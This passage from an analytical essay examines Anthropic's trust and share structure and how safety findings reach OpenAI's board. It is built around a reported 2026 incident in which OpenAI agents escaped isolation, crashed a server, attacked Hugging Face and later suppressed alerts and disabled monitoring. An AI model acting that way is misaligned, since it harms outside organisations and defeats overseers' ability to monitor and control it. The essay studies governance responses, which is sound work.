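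Critics doubted the trust's power long before the offering. AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI developers' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. According to a paper described by Fortune (2026) in June, Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

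Outside investors now look less able to end the trust by themselves. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so even a unanimous vote by their holders would fail if Founder LLC opposed it. If votes on ending the trust were counted the same way, investors would need the founders' support.

Mowshowitz thinks the real threat comes from inside the company, and concludes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Class E shares give employees votes but no money, which would be strange unless Anthropic wanted their consent for something important. This is consistent with his reading, but the filing's cover page does not list the "limited matters" on which employees vote, so it does not confirm that the trust is one of them.

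The charter before the offering protected the trust more strongly than the critics' descriptions suggest. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust against its will must be in the separate trust agreement. A promise in the charter to protect the Class T share would therefore not be enough if the founders and employees could change the agreement that governs the trustees.

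The founders and employees can therefore probably override the trust. The risk this poses depends on how many employees must agree. If half their votes were enough, four founders and half the staff could overcome the trustees. A threshold of 85% would protect the trust better, because a minority of just over 15% could block an override. But well over 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023, and a similar revolt could meet even the 85% threshold if Anthropic's trust-elected directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

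Some way of changing the trust is still reasonable, because the trustees elect their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a trust that had become incompetent or fallen under someone else's influence. Anthropic says in the filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and its structure would require directors to keep following the public benefit provisions even if someone else obtained the Class T stock. A waiting period would make an override safer. If the founders and employees had to vote twice, six months apart, they could remove a failing trust but could not easily use the override to win a dispute over an imminent release.

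Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. If those shares were worth $900 billion, the plaintiffs would need $90 billion of them. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but if the company and the founders broke it, the trustees might have to sue alone.

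The offering made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because the $2 million threshold for such lawsuits applies only to listed companies. At the offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 Anthropic shares, whereas the 2% stake otherwise required would cost about $22 billion. Courts would still defer to the directors, so the lower threshold encourages them to document their reasoning more than it encourages them to change it.

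### Pressure from investors and founders

Anthropic mainly argues that the structure protects its mission from investors who might want quicker profits. In the filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic has warned the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of the shares.

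The protection would help most clearly in a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis recalls Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so generous that the directors could hardly refuse it, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could consider what a buyer would do with the company's models. The founders could also defeat a merger in a shareholder vote, so a hostile company could not gain control just by offering investors enough money.

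Investors can still apply pressure through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss such a target, the company might lose money it had planned to spend on computing power, without Google ever voting against a director.

Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79.4 billion more from the offering. Together these are about three times the $69.8 billion it had to pay under its purchase and lease commitments over the following year. But those commitments total about $895 billion, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch.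 Anthropic's directors would then know in advance whether a proposed delay was merely expensive or would put the company in serious difficulty.

After Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial reasons for rushing a release. Both suggest good intentions, but boards exist partly because well-meaning managers can be wrong.

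The structure protects Anthropic much more from outside investors than from its founders. This matters because the founders are central to running the company. If they believed a model was safe despite test results suggesting otherwise, public shareholders could not outvote them, and only the trust's directors would have enough votes to stop them.

The balance will change as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Longer terms would let directors oppose managers without facing re-election the following year, but shareholders would also have to wait longer to replace a director who never opposed managers.

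## How safety information reaches directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can protect directors who vote to delay one. Neither power is much use if the directors don't know that something is wrong. Most of what they know about a model comes from people who work for the chief executive, and sometimes those people don't know about a problem themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's managers didn't learn that their own models had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

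### From a test result to the board

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model helps novices with ten harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. On nine of them, the model raises the novices' success rate by 3 percentage points. On the tenth, in which novices show the model photographs of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, it raises the rate by 53 points. The news about the tenth task has to pass through five handovers to reach the whole board:

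1. The researcher tells the head of the testing team, but only after three weeks of repeating the test, because the result could be a fluke.
2. The head of testing reports to the company's risk staff. Her report gives the average for the ten tasks, which is (9 × 3 + 53) / 10 = 8 points. The company's threshold is 20.
3. The risk staff brief the executive responsible for the release. They mention the tenth task in an appendix.
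4. The executive writes a paper for the board's safety committee. Engineers have since added a filter, so he leaves the problem out, although nobody has tested the filter.
5. The committee's chair gives the full board a ten-minute summary and says that the model passed.

Each person in this chain could defend what they did, and none of them lied. Sexton and Feldman, of the consulting firm FTI, describe similar problems at ordinary companies. Boards get long packages of data in standard templates, and the data is sometimes out of date. Many directors assume that whatever the risk committee passes on is complete. A risk officer who presents this material confidently can leave directors feeling that everything is under control. In a 2025 survey that Sexton and Feldman cite, about 80% of directors rated their board as effective at challenging management, but 64% wanted more contact with outside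 experts.

If people pass on 90% of serious findings at each of five handovers, 59% (0.9⁵) reach the board. Directors would never hear about the other 41%, even though everyone in the chain was fairly reliable. If there were a second, equally reliable route, and findings were lost on each route independently, only 17% (0.41 × 0.41) would be lost on both and 83% would reach the board.

The second route helps much less if it runs through the same executive and he badly wants to release the model. The table compares an executive who passes on 90% of serious findings with one who passes on 30%, with 90% still getting through every other handover. In the middle row, the routes are separate until they reach the executive, who decides once whether to pass on each finding. The findings he passes on then follow a single route.

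| Routes to the board | Executive passes on 90% | Executive passes on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One route, through the executive | 59% | 20% |
| Two routes, both through the executive | 75% | 25% |
| Two routes, one of which avoids the executive | 83% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, and real findings do not pass through each route with fixed, independent odds. A frightening result may reach directors faster than a dull one. Two routes that share no manager can also fail together, for instance if both depend on a researcher who is afraid to speak or on software that never recorded the problem.

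### Reports from managers

Management reports usually give directors more detail than any other source, but managers decide what goes into them. Since 2024, OpenAI's leaders have had to brief the SSC on the safety evaluations of major releases, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. This requirement covers the biological example fairly well, but it covers an incident during training or testing less well, because the company may not be planning a release at the time.

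OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate procedure for incidents. Reports may come from monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The framework does not specify when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should be told, though it refers to a more detailed response plan that may.

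### The Hugging Face incident

About 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the July attack during an internal test of their cyber skills. Not For Private Gain lists several warning signs from the two months before the attack. Most of the later dates below come from ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

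| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages. A team notices that month but does not realise what it means. | 60 before |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the cyber test, but advise that they need not stop it. | 14 before |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. | 7 before |
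| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after a repair. | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face. | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | 5 after |
| About 20 July | The two companies begin official contact. | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | 10 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI says the SSC is involved in its review. | 14 after |
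| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). | 46 after |

A board that relied on quarterly meetings would probably have missed all of this. If a committee meets every 91 days, there is about a 15% chance (14/91) that a meeting falls in the 14 days between the responders' advice and the attack, and about a 4% chance that one falls between the resumption of the tests and the attack. For example, a committee that met on 15 June and 15 September would have met 12 days before the responders linked the activity to the test, and then 66 days after the attack began.

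Directors on the SSC knew about the attack by 25 July at the latest. OpenAI said its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The public does not know when the directors first heard about the attack, or whether anyone had told them about the signs in May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as staff discovered each problem, and what the committee did in response.

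Telling the directors earlier might not have prevented the attack, because on 27 June they would presumably have heard the same reassuring advice that managers heard. But a director needs no technical training to ask what agent behavior would make staff stop the test, and Kolter, the SSC's chair, is an expert in machine learning. He might well have wanted to know why the agents were exchanging messages when OpenAI was trying to keep them apart.

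Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This is easier to see afterwards, once someone has separated the relevant signs from everything else that happened at the company in those two months. However, one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that odd behaviour had become routine, giving staff less reason to report it.

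A board can decide in advance which events managers must report, however minor they seem. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm about a critical security breach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no deadline for telling directors. A rule could require managers to tell the SSC's chair within a day whenever a model gains access that staff did not intend it to have. Nobody would then have to recognise the event's importance before reporting it. The chair would get some pointless calls, but that seems a minor drawback.

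### Warnings that nobody recorded

Even that rule would depend on someone noticing a problem. OpenAI has software that checks a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of trouble, but has acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". As a result, the series of five handovers never properly started.

Loss of control poses a difficulty that other risks don't, because the AI system being monitored may interfere with the monitoring. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A committee that received no alerts that month couldn't have concluded from this that the model was safe. Directors should therefore ask how many problems staff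 planted to test the monitors, and how many of those the monitors caught.

In November, OpenAI said it had since widened its monitoring of frontier models to most settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their restrictions, which is one way to produce known problems.

The Hugging Face attack was far from the only incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has found the same problem, and that the company has published detailed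 reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Even if managers wanted to tell the SSC about all 80 incidents, a two-hour meeting would allow only 90 seconds for each. If managers reported only the total, directors could not tell whether the agents had mostly opened files they shouldn't have or had repeatedly broken into other organisations. If managers picked the five worst, they would again control what directors saw. It would be better for managers to describe every incident in one line and let the committee choose five to examine.

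### Internal audit

Internal auditors can, in principle, report to the board without going through executives. Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, proposes in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that every frontier developer should have an internal audit function. He thinks auditors could find risk practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to go to their own manager or the press.

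Auditors would have been well placed to find the monitoring gap at OpenAI. They could have compared a list of the tests in progress with a list of the tests that the monitors covered, which requires persistence but little knowledge of machine learning. They would have been much less useful for judging what the agents' messages meant.

But auditors work through a plan, which might not have scheduled a review of monitoring until the autumn. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors being able to spot bad practices. Capture can be subtle. Auditors who hope to move into a better-paid job on the product side may soften a finding about the executive who runs it. Board control over the head of audit's job and pay protects that person, but does less to protect the rest of the team.

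SaferAI's researchers gave OpenAI's written framework no credit for internal audit, so it is not clear how much of this OpenAI already does. OpenAI's two boards also complicate who an auditor should report to. Internal auditors normally report to an audit committee, and the attorneys general required OpenAI Group to have a committee for audit and risk. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. Even if it does, it is part of the company's board, and the SSC, which has the power to halt a release, is part of the Foundation's board. An auditor who found unmonitored tests should therefore report them to the SSC as well, without first asking the company's managers.

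### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower can tell directors what a manager left out. In the biological example, the researcher might read that the model had passed and report the tenth task to the directors herself.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

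This gives directors a legal right to information that managers might prefer to keep from them, but it has several weaknesses:

- The company runs the channel, investigates the report and writes the response that directors read beside it.
- An engineer who maintains servers might not count as someone who works on safety risks, although that engineer could have been the first to see the crash on 4 July.
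- Anonymity means little if only six people knew about the test.
- A report made on 27 June could lawfully have reached directors at the end of September. SB 53 gives developers only 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, so California could know about an incident well before the board.

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's directors the law refers to. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation. The committee's members would probably still see reports sent to OpenAI Group's board, since each of them either sits on that board or may attend its meetings. OpenAI could remove the doubt by sending every report directly to the SSC, within days when the danger is urgent.

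### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are unlikely to use any channel if they expect to lose their jobs for using it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They then published a letter addressed to OpenAI's directors and the SSC, among others. The dispute over the dismissals is about what the three had done beforehand, not about the letter.

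Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says his exit call was about speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT team to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Balesni called the stated reasons "pretextual".

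OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Financial Express, OpenAI also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that their letter does not mention. The company says it agrees with the letter that developers must remain able to monitor their models, and that it is still committed to outside assessors.

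Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which is normal in an employment dispute but makes its most serious claim impossible to check. The researchers have given more detail, but only about their own version. Both sides could be partly right. The letter says staff were developing policies during the investigation, so someone could break a confidentiality rule while doing what they believed the job required.

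The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak and unsure what they may discuss with outside experts, while OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day. If fear reduced the share of serious findings that researchers pass on from 90% to 70%, the share reaching the board by one route would fall from 59% to 46%. With two routes it would still fall, from 83% to 71%, because both routes start with the same employees.

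The letter also says that board members and executives supported Balesni's work on keeping models easy to monitor, and that he coordinated with them on it. If so, at least one researcher had direct contact with directors, which is probably faster than any formal channel. But such contact depends on personal relationships, and the directors lose it when the researcher leaves.

The SSC could ask OpenAI to notify it before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with outside assessors, and could have a lawyer of its own choosing review the evidence. At least one group without a stake in the dispute would then know what had happened. Some employees might raise a concern mainly to protect their jobs, and the review would delay the removal of someone who really was leaking secrets, though OpenAI could suspend that person's access in the meantime.

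### What the embedded assessors can see

Outside assessors can tell directors things that no employee is willing to say. They are most useful when they have access well before a release. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. An assessor who receives only the model cannot check that coverage.

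With deeper access, METR and Redwood Research helped reveal the scale of the attack in their August report. But the report describes the investigation as "brief" and came six weeks too late to prevent anything. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

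OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which models learn from rewards.
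- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix problems.

These subjects are useful, and two of them bear directly on what went wrong in July, but the access is narrower than the promise suggested. The right-hand column below draws on Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

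| | What "employee-like access" suggests | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Any colleague who is willing to talk | Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. |
| Internal messages | The company's Slack | No assessor has access to Slack. |
| Models and documents | Whatever the work requires | Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or if sharing it is not technically feasible. |
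| Time | Open-ended | Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. |
| Publishing | Very little, since employees have to keep secrets | Assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. |

The assessors have more freedom to publish than an employee would. Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unflattering. These terms let readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

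The restrictions on conversations are the most worrying. Suppose the researcher who found the problem with the tenth task is not on the approved list. If she approaches Apollo, its staff have to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. She may reasonably expect her manager to find out, which this route was supposed to prevent. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also thinks only two of the four assessors can talk to employees at all.

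OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The current terms are still not "employee-like", although a developer has good reasons to restrict some material, such as details that would help someone make a weapon, and a pilot is a sensible way to start. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right. Korbak, who is not a neutral observer, calls the September promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back.

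### Whether assessors report to directors

It is not publicly clear whether the assessors report to OpenAI's directors or to its managers, but most of the known terms suggest they report to managers. OpenAI signed the agreements, approves which staff Apollo may interview and decides what is confidential. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers. That makes sense for finding faults in training, but it does little to inform a board.

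OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for outside assessors to report to a board committee. The SSC should therefore see the results in some form, though the accord would be much less useful if managers summarised the results first.

Directors can read whatever the assessors publish, but it would omit confidential details and might appear months after the assessors found a problem. If Apollo discovered in the second week of an assessment that a model was hiding its actions from monitors, the directors would need to know before training continued.

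Anthropic should face the same questions about its own programme, since a pledge of employee-level access does not guarantee that assessors can speak to any employee or take a finding directly to the board. It does have a related advantage, because managers cannot pick a sympathetic reviewer by themselves when its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests an outside review of a Risk Report.

OpenAI could go further by letting the SSC hire its own assessors at the company's expense. The assessors would send the committee their full findings, including anything the company considered confidential, and could call its chair the same day about something urgent. Managers would see the findings at the same time and could correct mistakes, but could not delay the report. The company would lose some control over its secrets, though only to directors who already have a duty to protect them. The committee's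 part-time members would also need staff to help them read the reports.
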